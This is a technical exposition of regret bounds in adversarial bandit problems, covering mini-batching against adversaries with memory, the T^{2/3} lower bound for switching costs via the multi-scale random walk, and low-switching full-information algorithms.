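| Block length $\tau$ | Learning cost | Memory cost | Leftover rounds | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10,332 | 909,091 | 11 | 919,434 |
| 47 (chosen without knowing $m$) | 21,356 | 212,766 | 47 | 234,169 |
| 345 (tuned to $m = 10$) | 57,861 | 28,986 | 345 | 87,192 |
| 1,600 (tuned to $m = 100$) | 124,605 | 6,250 | 1,600 | 132,455 |

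At the best block length, the learning term in the bound is twice the memory term because the learning term changes more slowly with $\tau$. For the same reason, blocks that are too long raise the bound less than blocks that are too short, so it is safer to guess high when the opponent's memory is uncertain. If the true memory is 10, a learner that guesses 100 gets a bound of about 132,000, while one that guesses 1 chooses blocks of about 74 rounds and gets a bound of about 162,000.

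Even the tuned bound is weak compared with the bound of about 3,100 on EXP3's regret against an oblivious adversary. After a million rounds, the tuned bound still allows an average regret of 0.087 per round. But it is a guarantee against the worst adversary with memory 10, and a particular adversary may cause much less regret. The part of the bound due to memory assumes that on all of the first $m$ rounds of every block, the learner's past actions make its loss 1 when the comparator's would have been 0.

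### What the learner gains by knowing $m$

A learner that knows $m$ can tune the block length, as in the example. With EXP3 as the base algorithm, the bound becomes approximately

$$1.89\,(7mk\ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

so the factor $m+1$ falls to order $m^{1/3}$. A memory 1,000 times as long then makes the bound only ten times as large.

The learner can also discard the losses from the first $m$ rounds of each block and give the base algorithm the average of the other $\tau - m$. This average depends only on the current block's action, so the base algorithm faces an oblivious adversary. The discarded rounds still count toward the learner's regret, so the bound improves only slightly. The base algorithm's contribution to the bound becomes $(\tau - m)R(T/\tau)$, and in the example, where $\tau = 345$, the bound falls from about 87,200 to 85,500. The reduction from $m+1$ to order $m^{1/3}$ comes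 from the block length.

Discarding matters more for the choice of base algorithm, since it makes any algorithm with a good bound against oblivious adversaries sufficient. Without discarding, the adversary still reacts to the base algorithm's past choices, but if $\tau > m$, the average loss of a block depends only on the actions in that block and the previous one. Arora and colleagues note that a base algorithm with an external-regret bound against adversaries of memory 1 is therefore sufficient, whatever the original $m$.

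The theorem does not apply when $\tau \le m$. The loss in every round of a block can then depend on actions from before the block, and the term $Tm/\tau$ in the regret bound is at least $T$, the most a learner can lose. The algorithm itself can also fail in this case. With $\tau = 1$, the mini-batched algorithm is just the base algorithm, and EXP3 has linear policy regret against Tit-for-Tat, which has memory 1.

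A block length chosen without knowing $m$ will eventually exceed any fixed memory, because it grows with $T$. For EXP3 this happens when $T > 7m^3k\ln k$. With two actions, this takes about 9,700 rounds for a memory of 10 and about 9.7 million for a memory of 100. A learner that plays a million rounds uses blocks of 47, so it has no guarantee against an adversary with a memory of 100.

The formulas also require the learner to know $T$ in advance. *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (2021) avoids this by lengthening the blocks as the game goes on. The total loss per block then grows too, so the usual analysis of the base algorithm needs to be adapted, because it assumes a fixed range of losses.

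### Larger action sets and newer base algorithms

Mini-batching also works when the actions are points in space or subsets of a collection. In bandit convex optimization, the learner picks a point from a convex set in $d$ dimensions and the loss is a convex function of that point, while bandit linear optimization is the special case of linear losses. In bandit submodular minimization, the learner picks a subset of $k$ items. The loss $f$ satisfies $f(A \cup B) + f(A \cap B) \le f(A) + f(B)$ for all subsets $A$ and $B$, a form of diminishing returns. Arora and colleagues took the best suitable algorithm they had for each problem and applied the conversion:

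| Problem | External regret of the base algorithm | Block length | Policy regret in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ actions | $\sqrt{T}$ | order $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Convex losses | $T^{3/4}$ | order $T^{1/5}$ | $T^{4/5}$ |
| Linear losses | $T^{2/3}$ | order $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$, or $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms if $m$ is known |
| Submodular losses | $T^{2/3}$ | order $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

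In the linear case, an algorithm by Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin had external regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, but its bound covered only oblivious adversaries. Discarding let a learner that knew $m$ use this algorithm. A learner that didn't know $m$ had to use one with $q = 2/3$.

Large constants also shorten the blocks. For linear losses in $d$ dimensions, the block length is $\tau = (15d)^{-3/4}T^{1/4}$. In ten dimensions, this is less than one round when $T$ is a million, and it exceeds a memory of 10 only when $T$ is above about 34 billion.

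Better base algorithms have since improved these rates. For convex losses, *Online Newton Method for Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) gives a computationally efficient algorithm whose external regret is at most $d^{3.5}\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on dimension to $d^{3/2}$. Its bound also holds when the adversary adapts its losses to the learner's past actions, as the conversion requires. With $q = 1/2$ and $C$ of order $d^{3/2}$, mini-batching gives policy regret of order $(m+1)\,d\,T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. This improves on $T^{4/5}$ for convex losses and $T^{3/4}$ for linear ones, and the learner no longer needs to know $m$ to reach $T^{2/3}$ in the linear case.

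The same algorithm should help with submodular losses. The Lovász extension of a submodular function is a convex function on the cube $[0,1]^k$. Its value at a point $x$ is the expected loss of the set of items $i$ with $x_i \ge \theta$, where $\theta$ is a random threshold between 0 and 1. A learner could run the convex algorithm on the cube, draw a threshold and play the resulting set. It would then observe the extension's value plus bounded noise, which Bakhtiari and colleagues allow. Policy regret would be of order $(m+1)\,k\,T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors.

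All of these conversions need a stronger assumption than the one Arora and colleagues state, which is that the loss is convex (or linear, or submodular) in the current action with the past held fixed. A learner that repeats a point throughout a block changes the past as well. For example, if actions lie between 0 and 1, the loss $x_{t-1}(1 - x_t)$ is linear in the current action. But repeating $x$ gives a loss of $x(1-x)$ per round, which is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. This loss is not convex, so an algorithm's guarantees for convex losses do not apply to it.

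*Online Learning for Adversaries with Memory* (Anava, Hazan and Mannor, 2015) instead requires $f_t(x, \dots, x)$ to be convex in the repeated action $x$. This is enough if the learner discards the first $m$ losses of each block. If the learner keeps them, the loss should be jointly convex in all $m+1$ actions. The result for $k$ separate actions assumes nothing about the shape of the losses.

For $k$ separate actions, the exponent of $T$ has stayed at $2/3$, and newer base algorithms have improved only the dependence on $k$. *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* (2022) uses Tsallis-INF, a bandit algorithm whose external regret is at most $4\sqrt{kJ} + 1$, with no logarithm of $k$. With a switching cost of $c$, a learner that plays blocks of length $\tau$ switches at most once per block, so the memory cost is at most $cT/\tau$. The best block length is of order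 $c^{2/3}k^{-1/3}T^{1/3}$, which gives regret of order $(ck)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Removing the logarithm makes little practical difference. EXP3's bound is smaller for fewer than about ten actions, and for 1,000 actions Tsallis-INF lowers the $T^{2/3}$ bound by about 30 percent.

### The full-information forerunner

Merhav and colleagues had used blocks a decade earlier, for learners with full information. Anava and colleagues describe the method as dividing the game into about $T^{2/3}$ equal blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds each and holding one decision throughout each block. Full information does not change the best block length much, because an exponential-weights algorithm still has external regret of order $\sqrt{J}$ over $J$ blocks. Arora and colleagues point out that their result also covers full information, since a learner can ignore the additional losses it sees. Their advance was a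 conversion that works for any base algorithm and has a shorter proof.

Merhav and colleagues compared the learner with finite-state strategies, a richer set of alternatives than constant actions. These strategies choose each action according to the state of a machine with a fixed number of states. Some of their key properties no longer hold when losses have memory, and Merhav and colleagues found it most suitable to compare the learner with an infinite family of randomized finite-state strategies. The total excess loss against that family is of order $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$, only slightly more than for a finite set of strategies.

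### Exploring separately within each epoch

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues obtain the same rate for bandit feedback with a different method. Their learner divides the game into $J$ epochs, with $J$ of order $T^{2/3}$, and uses most of each epoch for exploitation and a few short intervals for exploration. It uses Hedge to choose the exploitation action once per epoch. Hedge requires a loss for every action, but the learner sees only the loss of the action it plays, so it uses the exploration intervals to get the missing losses.

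To test an action $x$, the learner plays a fixed base action $x_0$ for $m+1$ rounds and then $x$ for another $m+1$. By the last round of each half, the adversary's memory contains only that half's action, so the learner observes $f_t(x_0, \dots, x_0)$ and later $f_t(x, \dots, x)$. The learner then gives Hedge the rescaled difference between these two values.

The learner uses the base action because Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues allow the level of the losses to drift over time. In any one round the possible losses lie within an interval of width $w$, but this interval may move, and the loss of a repeated action may change by up to $D$ from one round to the next. Raw losses can therefore drift far outside any fixed range, but the difference between two losses observed $m+1$ rounds apart is at most $B = w + (m+1)D$, so the learner can rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.

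The learner draws the positions of the intervals at random before the epoch begins. If each test is equally likely to fall anywhere in the epoch, its result is an unbiased estimate for the whole epoch. But the intervals must not overlap, and choosing uniformly among all non-overlapping arrangements would favor positions near the beginning and end. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues solve this by arranging the epoch's rounds in a circle, which makes every position equally likely. The test results don't depend on Hedge's choices, so its losses are oblivious and its standard bound applies.

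With $k$ actions, the policy regret is at most

$$2B(2m+1)J + 4B\,\frac{T}{J}\sqrt{J\ln k} + \frac{wT}{J} + 2(m+1)wkJ.$$

The exploration term is $2(m+1)wkJ$, and the term $2B(2m+1)J$ accounts for the rounds after a change of action in which earlier actions still affect the loss. Both grow with the number of epochs, $J$. The term for Hedge's learning falls as $1/\sqrt{J}$, and $wT/J$ accounts for an incomplete final epoch. With $J$ of order $T^{2/3}$ and a drift $D$ that grows no faster than $\sqrt{\ln T}$, the total is $\widetilde{O}(T^{2/3})$.

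For two actions, a memory of 10 and a million rounds, setting $J = 10{,}000$ gives epochs of 100 rounds, and the learner spends 44 rounds of each epoch exploring. With ten actions, exploration would take 220 rounds, so the learner would need longer epochs. If the losses stay between 0 and 1, the learner doesn't need the base action, and tuning the number of epochs gives regret of order $(mk\ln k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the same as for mini-batched EXP3 with a known memory.

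### A logarithmic improvement for switching costs

For an oblivious adversary with a switching cost of 1, Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, shows that a learner can do better than by merely holding each action for longer, though only by a logarithmic factor. The new algorithm's regret is of order

$$k^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{\ln(2 + T/k)}\right)^{2/3},$$

or of order $T$ if that is smaller, and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

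Simple blocks waste information because the learner compares actions it played at different times, and the general level of the losses may have changed in between. In Gan's algorithm, the learner usually picks two candidate actions for a block and switches between them at a random time. Losses just before and just after the switch tend to share a level, so their difference is a better measure of how the actions compare. The algorithm compares average losses over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds on either side of the switch and weights all window sizes equally. Rounds next to the switch count the most because they appear in every comparison.

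Holding an action for many rounds also correlates the losses within a block, which would invalidate the analysis. The algorithm offsets these correlations by sometimes taking a "detour" after a randomly chosen round, temporarily playing a newly drawn action. A detour is more likely if the loss on that round was high. The algorithm still makes at most four switches within a block.

This improvement does not carry over directly to other adversaries with memory. Under switching costs, the rounds just after a switch are the most informative, but in those rounds a general adversary may still be reacting to the previous action. A mini-batching learner that knows $m$ discards the losses from those rounds.

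## Why switching costs force T^{2/3} under bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, no learner can improve the $T^{2/3}$ rate of mini-batching to $\sqrt{T}$. The lower bound holds even when the adversary fixes all losses before the game, except for an added loss of 1 whenever the learner changes its action.

The switching cost depends only on the current and previous actions, so the adversary has memory 1. A lower bound for switching costs therefore also applies to adversaries with larger memory, up to a factor of two from rescaling the losses.

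A constant action never pays the charge. If $M$ is the number of times the learner switches, its policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(X_t) + M\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(y).$$

### The price of finding a small gap

Suppose one of two actions loses $\epsilon$ less than the other on every round, and the learner can compare them only by switching. Suppose each switch gives one noisy measurement of the difference between their losses. The learner then needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ switches to find the better action, and each switch adds 1 to its regret. If it ignores the difference instead, its regret can be as high as $\epsilon T$.

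The adversary does best with a gap $\epsilon$ that gives the learner the same regret whether it switches enough to find the better action or ignores the difference. Setting $1/\epsilon^2 = \epsilon T$ gives $\epsilon = T^{-1/3}$ and a regret of $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the gap is 0.01 and the regret is about 10,000. With a gap of 0.1, the learner could find the better action with about 100 switches, and with a gap of 0.001, it could ignore the difference and have a regret of at most 1,000.

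Without switching costs, the learner loses only $\epsilon$ each time it tries the worse action for comparison, and the balance gives the usual $\sqrt{T}$ regret.

We can use the same reasoning to predict how regret depends on the number of actions $k$ and the switching cost $c$. The learner needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ switches for each action, so switching during the search adds about $ck/\epsilon^2$ to the regret. The worst gap is then $(ck/T)^{1/3}$, and the regret is of order $(ck)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

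This argument assumes that every comparison needs a switch, which is false for ordinary random losses. Suppose each loss is 0 or 1, drawn independently on every round, with the two actions' average losses close to 1/2 and 0.01 apart. A learner could play one action for 40,000 rounds and then the other for 40,000, and comparing the two averages would identify the better action with probability above 99 percent. The learner would incur one or two switching costs and lose about 400 by playing the worse action, far less than 10,000. To force a larger loss, the adversary needs losses that reveal nothing about which action is better while the learner stays on one action.

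### A random walk that hides the gap

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues achieve this with a random walk. Let $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_T$ be independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and let $Z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The losses of the two actions are

$$L_t(1) = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\xi_s, \qquad L_t(2) = L_t(1) + Z\,T^{-1/3}.$$

The losses of the two actions follow the same random path, except that the second stays slightly above or below the first for the whole game. A learner with full information would see on the first round which action is better, but under bandit feedback it sees only the loss of the action it plays each round.

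While the learner stays on one action, each new loss equals the previous loss plus fresh noise. This is true of both actions and both values of $Z$, so staying on one action reveals nothing about which is better, no matter how many rounds it lasts. If the learner switches from action 1 to action 2, the loss changes by $\xi_t + Z\,T^{-1/3}$, which is one noisy reading of $Z$, and the learner must switch again to get another.

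Against these random losses, every learner has expected regret of at least $T^{2/3}/10$, or 1,000 over a million rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues then show that for every learner there is a fixed sequence of losses that forces regret of at least $T^{2/3}/40$. The constant is smaller because they also want the sequence to have no large jumps. Regret reaches $T^{2/3}/40$ with probability at least 1/40, while a jump above $\sqrt{3\ln t + 16}$ occurs with probability at most 1/80. Since the first probability is larger, some sequence has both high regret and no such jump.

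The defect is that the losses don't stay within any fixed interval. After $t$ rounds the walk has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$, or 1,000 after a million rounds, but the standard problem requires losses between 0 and 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues allowed the range of losses to drift and called the fixed-range case an open problem. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) thought the $T^{2/3}$ rate might be an artifact of the larger range.

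Shrinking the walk to fit in a fixed interval makes the lower bound too weak. The adversary has to reduce the noise in each step to about $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a learner needs only about $1/(T\epsilon^2)$ switches to detect a gap of $\epsilon$. Balancing the cost of these switches against the regret of $\epsilon T$ from always playing the worse action gives $\epsilon = T^{-2/3}$ and regret of order $T^{1/3}$, which is less than the $\sqrt{T}$ that an adversary can force without switching costs.

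### The multi-scale random walk

Dekel and colleagues solved the problem by changing which earlier round each loss builds on. They give every round $t$ a "parent", an earlier round $\rho(t)$, and define

$$W_0 = 0, \qquad W_t = W_{\rho(t)} + \xi_t,$$

where the $\xi_t$ are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. A plain random walk has $\rho(t) = t-1$. If $\rho(t) = 0$ for every round, the values are independent noise.

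Two properties of $\rho$, its depth and its width, determine whether the construction works. The depth is the largest number of steps needed to reach 0 from any round by repeatedly moving to the parent. It equals the largest number of noise terms in any $W_t$, so it determines how far the losses can wander. The width measures how much a single switch can reveal. It is the largest number, over all $s$, of rounds from $s$ onward whose parents come before $s$. If the learner switches on round $s$, its action in each of these rounds may differ from its action on the parent round, which lets it compare the two.

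| Process | Parent of round $t$ | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | $0$ | $1$ | $T$ |
| Plain random walk | $t-1$ | $T$ | $1$ |
| Multi-scale random walk | $t - 2^{\delta(t)}$ | at most $\lfloor\log_2 T\rfloor + 1$ | at most $\lfloor\log_2 T\rfloor + 1$ |

Independent noise stays in a small range, but one switch can make all later rounds informative, as in the example with 40,000 rounds on each action. The plain walk limits each switch to one informative round but wanders too far. The multi-scale walk keeps both quantities small. In its definition, $2^{\delta(t)}$ is the largest power of two that divides $t$. Equivalently, one writes $t$ in binary and changes its last 1 to 0:

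| $t$ | Binary | $\rho(t)$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 0 | $\xi_1$ |
| 2 | 0010 | 0 | $\xi_2$ |
| 3 | 0011 | 2 | $\xi_2+\xi_3$ |
| 4 | 0100 | 0 | $\xi_4$ |
| 5 | 0101 | 4 | $\xi_4+\xi_5$ |
| 6 | 0110 | 4 | $\xi_4+\xi_6$ |
| 7 | 0111 | 6 | $\xi_4+\xi_6+\xi_7$ |
| 8 | 1000 | 0 | $\xi_8$ |

Each step to a parent removes a 1 from the round number's binary form, so the depth is at most the number of binary digits in $T$, which is 20 for a million rounds.

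The width is just as small. If a learner switches on round 5 of an eight-round game, rounds 5, 6 and 8 have parents before the switch (rounds 4, 4 and 0). Round 7's parent is round 6, when the learner was already playing the new action, so the switch doesn't separate them. In a game of a million rounds, a switch can separate at most 20 rounds from their parents.

In rounds with parent 0, the learner can compare its loss with the known value of $W_0$ even if it has never switched. Dekel and colleagues therefore count the learner's first action as a switch, which adds only 1 to the regret.

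To generate the losses, the adversary picks the best action $\chi$ uniformly at random and sets

$$L_t(x) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\tfrac12 + W_t - \epsilon\,\mathbf{1}[x=\chi]\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{9\log_2 T}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{k^{1/3}T^{-1/3}}{9\log_2 T}.$$

The function clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Clipping rarely matters, since with probability at least 5/6 the value $\tfrac12 + W_t$ stays between 1/6 and 5/6 for the whole game. For a game of a million rounds, $\sigma$ is about 0.0056, and the standard deviation of $W_t$ never exceeds 0.025. An ordinary random walk with steps of the same size would end with a standard deviation of 5.6.

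Later authors have reused the construction, and *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (2019) calls it the main tool for proving lower bounds with switching costs.

### Why identifying the best action takes many switches

The proof can treat the learner as deterministic. A randomized learner amounts to picking a deterministic strategy at random before the game, so a lower bound on expected regret that holds for every deterministic learner against these random losses also holds for every randomized one. If a learner's regret averages at least $r$ over the random loss sequences, then its expected regret is at least $r$ on at least one fixed sequence.

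Let $Q_i$ be the distribution of the losses the learner observes when action $i$ is best, and let $Q_0$ be their distribution in an imaginary game where all actions have the same loss. If $Q_i$ is close to $Q_0$, the learner can hardly tell that action $i$ is better. The proof measures the distance between them by relative entropy, which is zero for identical distributions and adds up over the rounds.

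If the learner played $i$ on both round $t$ and its parent round, or on neither, its new loss equals the loss on the parent round plus fresh noise under both $Q_0$ and $Q_i$. Given the losses the learner saw earlier, round $t$ then contributes nothing to the relative entropy. If the learner played $i$ on exactly one of the two rounds, the conditional mean of the new loss differs by $\epsilon$ between $Q_0$ and $Q_i$. The round then contributes $\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$, the relative entropy between two normal distributions with variance $\sigma^2$ and means $\epsilon$ apart.

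A round can contribute only if the learner switched to or from $i$ after the parent round and no later than round $t$. By the definition of the width $w$, each switch can do this for at most $w$ rounds. If $M_i$ is the number of switches to or from action $i$, the relative entropy over the whole game is therefore at most

$$\frac{\epsilon^2 w}{2\sigma^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_0}[M_i].$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a statement about probabilities. The probability of any event $A$ that depends on the learner's observations can differ between the two distributions by at most the square root of half the relative entropy:

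$$|Q_0(A) - Q_i(A)| \le \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\sqrt{w\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_0}[M_i]}.$$

With two actions and a million rounds, $\epsilon/\sigma$ is about 0.0126 and $w$ is at most 20. Ten switches can therefore change the probability of any event by at most 0.09, and 100 switches by at most 0.28. But the learner can gain at most $\epsilon T$, or about 70, by finding the better action, so the switching cost of 100 switches exceeds the possible gain.

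For two actions, the rest of the argument has two cases. If the expected number of switches is at least of order $T^{2/3}/\log T$, the switching costs alone give the required regret. If the expected number grows more slowly, the difference in probabilities tends to zero. The learner then behaves almost the same way whichever action is better, so on average it spends about half the game on the worse one. Its regret is of order $\epsilon T$, which is also of order $T^{2/3}/\log T$.

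For $k$ actions, Dekel and colleagues average over the possible best actions. Each switch involves at most two actions, so the average of $M_i$ is at most $2M/k$, and this is how the number of actions enters the bound. For a learner that never switches more than $\epsilon T$ times, they obtain

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \frac{\epsilon T}{3} - \frac{2\epsilon^2T\sqrt{\log_2 T}}{\sigma\sqrt{k}}\,\mu + \mu^2, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{Q_0}[M]}.$$

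The first term is the loss from not knowing the best action, reduced to allow for clipping. The second is the most that switching can reduce this loss, and the third is the total switching cost. With the chosen $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$, the right-hand side is smallest when the learner makes $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(81\log_2 T)$ switches on average, and even then it is at least $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(50\log_2 T)$.

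The restriction to $\epsilon T$ switches costs a factor of two. One can take any learner and make it keep its current action for good once it reaches that limit. By then it has already paid about $\epsilon T$ in switching costs, and staying on a worse action loses at most another $\epsilon T$, so this change at most doubles its regret. For every learner with bandit feedback and every $T \ge \max\{k, 6\}$, some fixed sequence of losses between 0 and 1 therefore gives

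$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \frac{k^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{100\log_2 T}.$$

Together with mini-batching, this fixes the minimax regret under switching costs at $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors.

### Other costs, other losses and longer memories

For a switching cost of $c$, the adversary widens the gap by a factor of $c^{1/3}$. The same proof then gives a lower bound of order $(ck)^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log T$, provided $T > c\max\{k,6\}$. The cost may depend on $T$. With a constant number of actions, $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ equals $\sqrt{T}$ when $c = 1/\sqrt{T}$, so smaller costs do not affect the growth rate. Over a million rounds, this threshold is 0.001 per switch, ignoring constants and logarithms.

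The lower bound also holds if every loss is either 0 or 1. The adversary sets the loss of action $x$ to 1 with probability $L_t(x)$ and to 0 otherwise. The best action keeps its advantage on average, and the randomness only adds noise to what the learner sees.

The bound for general $c$ has a consequence for longer memories that Dekel and colleagues do not mention. Suppose an adversary with memory $m$ uses the losses $\ell_t$ from the switching-cost game as follows. The learner's loss is $\ell_t(x)/2$ if it has played $x$ on the current round and the previous $m$ rounds, and 1 otherwise. (In the first $m$ rounds, only the actions played so far count.) After every switch, the learner incurs a loss of 1 on at least $m$ rounds and learns nothing from them.

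Any learner for this game can be turned into one for the switching-cost game. The new learner stays on the old action during the uninformative rounds and switches only when the original learner has settled on another action. Its loss is lower by at least 1/2 on each of those rounds, or $m/2$ per switch. The original learner's regret is therefore at least half the new learner's regret with losses $\ell_t$ and a switching cost of $m$. The adversary can force regret of order $(mk)^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log T$, which matches the upper bound for mini-batching with a known memory, apart from logarithms, so the factor $m^{1/3}$ in that bound is unavoidable.

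Dekel and colleagues also apply their result to Markov decision processes, where the loss depends on both a state and the action, and the action influences the next state. In the adversarial deterministic version, each action leads to a definite next state, but the losses may change arbitrarily over time. Switching costs are a special case with $k$ states, in which the state is the previous action. The lower bound therefore applies to this version too, and Dekel and Hazan proved a matching upper bound, so the minimax regret is $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. The same lower bound holds for processes with random transitions, since they include the deterministic ones.

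In combinatorial bandits, a learner chooses several arms at once. *Adversarial Combinatorial Bandits with Switching Costs* (2024) adapts the proof to a switching cost for each arm the learner changes, though its upper and lower bounds do not yet match.

### Low regret requires frequent switching

The bound for general $c$ also limits algorithms when switching has no cost. Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of order $T^\alpha$, not counting switches. Dekel and colleagues prove that some sequence of losses forces it to switch on the order of $T^{2(1-\alpha)}$ times, up to logarithmic factors. EXP3 has $\alpha = 1/2$, so an adversary can force a number of switches almost proportional to $T$. The lower bound falls to order $T^{2/3}$ switches for an algorithm with regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and to order $\sqrt{T}$ for one with regret of order $T^{3/4}$.

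The proof introduces an artificial switching cost. Suppose that EXP3 never made more than $T^{0.9}$ switches, and that each switch cost $c = T^{-0.44}$. Its regret including switching costs would then be of order $T^{0.5} + T^{0.46}$. But the lower bound on regret with this switching cost is $c^{1/3}T^{2/3} = T^{0.52}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is larger when $T$ is large, so EXP3 must sometimes make more than $T^{0.9}$ switches. The same argument works for every exponent below 1.

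Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, study the trade-off directly by giving the learner a budget of $S$ free switches and allowing no more. The minimax regret is then

$$\min\left\{T\sqrt{\frac{k}{S}},\; T\right\}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Dekel and colleagues had already derived the dependence on $T$ and $S$ from their lower bound, but without the right dependence on $k$. With two actions and a million rounds, the formula gives about 141,000 for a budget of 100 switches, 14,100 for 10,000 and 1,410 for a million. Regret falls steadily all the way to $S = T$, where the formula becomes the ordinary bandit rate $\sqrt{kT}$.

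The result for switching costs follows from the budget formula if the learner chooses its own budget. The total $T\sqrt{k/S} + cS$ is smallest when $S$ is of order $k^{1/3}(T/c)^{2/3}$, which makes the total of order $(ck)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

In these bounds, the adversary chooses the gap between the actions. *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* considers random losses in which the gap $\Delta$ between the actions' average losses stays fixed. For any algorithm with worst-case regret of order $T^{2/3}$ including switching costs, some losses of this kind force regret of order $\min\{1/\Delta^2, T^{2/3}\}$, up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with the estimate that detecting a gap of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ switches.

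### The missing logarithm

The lower bound of Dekel and colleagues is smaller than the upper bound from mini-batching by a factor of $\log T$. Gan's algorithm, which uses randomly timed switches and detours, lowers the upper bound by a factor of order $\ln^{2/3}(2+T/k)$. Gan proves a lower bound that matches this new upper bound up to a constant, using a proof that changes the multi-scale walk in two ways.

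The first change allows more noise. Dekel and colleagues keep $\sigma$ near $1/\log T$ so that the walk probably never leaves the permitted range. Gan sets $\sigma$ near $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ and accepts that clipping will affect some rounds. The standard deviation of $W_t$ is still at most 1/8, and clipping reduces the average gap on any round by at most 4/49 of its size (about 8 percent).

The extra noise makes each switch less informative. A switch contributes relative entropy of up to about $w\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$, where $w$ is about $\log T$. With the smaller noise, this is of order $\epsilon^2\log^3 T$, so the learner needs about $1/(\epsilon^2\log^3 T)$ switches to find the gap. Balancing this number against $\epsilon T$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}/\log T$. With Gan's noise, the relative entropy per switch falls to about $\epsilon^2\log^2 T$, and the same calculation gives $T^{2/3}/\log^{2/3}T$.

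The second change replaces $\log T$ with $\log(T/k)$. Gan divides the game into $k$ blocks and runs an independent walk in each, so the walk's depth and width depend on the block length. Each restart gives the learner a few rounds with a known starting level, but this extra information is shared among $k$ possible best actions and is too small to change the rate. The change matters when the number of actions is large compared with the number of rounds.

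Gan's result also corrects *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs*, which claimed that its block-based method was optimal up to a constant. According to Gan, the paper based this claim on the lower bound of Dekel and colleagues but left out the bound's logarithmic denominator.

### How much regret the theorem guarantees

For two actions and a million rounds, the bound $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2 T)$ is only about 6.3. An adversary can force far more regret without any switching costs. Suppose a fair coin decides on each round which action has a loss of 1 and which has a loss of 0. Every learner then loses 500,000 on average, even with full information. The action that turns out better by chance has a total loss about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)} \approx 399$ lower on average. For any learner, some fixed sequence of losses therefore gives at least this much regret. This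 is an elementary case of the lower bound of order $\sqrt{kT}$ that Auer and colleagues prove for bandits.

Tighter algebra would not raise the figure of 6.3 much, because the adversary in the proof uses a gap of only 0.00007 in this example. With that gap, a learner that picked one action at random and kept it for all million rounds would have an expected regret of about 35. About eight switches minimize the bound.

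For two actions, the bound of Dekel and colleagues exceeds the coin-flip bound $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$ only after about $10^{20}$ rounds. Gan's lower bound, with a constant of 1/200, exceeds it after about $10^{17}$ rounds and is only about 11 for a million rounds. Gan's upper bound has a constant of 310, so Gan's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 62,000. For a million rounds, the upper bound is about 700,000, much weaker than the roughly 40,000 that EXP3 guarantees with blocks of about 74 rounds and a switching cost of 1.

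The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in very long games, and it doesn't show that a learner must incur a regret of 10,000 over a million rounds. With two actions and a switching cost of 1, the bounds above put the minimax regret over that many rounds between 399 and about 40,000.

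## What changes when the learner sees more than its own loss

With full-information feedback, the regret rate returns to $\sqrt{T}$ even with switching costs. For example, an investor who pays a commission on every trade can hold one stock for months and still look up how the others performed each day, so she never has to trade just to gather information.

The random walk hides the better action under bandit feedback, but not when the learner sees every action's loss. In Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' method, the learner subtracts each round's lowest loss from all the others, which removes the walk and leaves only the differences between actions.

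### Learning without switching

Hedge alone is not enough, because it draws a new action on every round. If two actions have nearly equal weights, it switches on about half of all rounds, or 500,000 times in a million. Dekel and colleagues cite two algorithms whose regret, switching costs included, is of order $\sqrt{T\ln k}$: follow the lazy leader, by Kalai and Vempala (2005), and shrinking dartboard, by Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler (2010). Follow the lazy leader adds random noise to each action's past losses and plays the action with the lowest total, arranging the noise so that the leader rarely changes. Shrinking dartboard uses the same weights as Hedge but usually keeps the previous action:

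1. Give every action a weight of 1 and draw the first action uniformly at random.
2. Play the current action $X_t$ and observe the loss $\ell_t(i)$ of every action $i$.
3. Multiply the weight of each action by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate.
4. Keep $X_t$ with probability $e^{-\eta\ell_t(X_t)}$, the factor by which its weight has just shrunk. Otherwise, draw an action in proportion to the new weights.
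5. Return to step 2.

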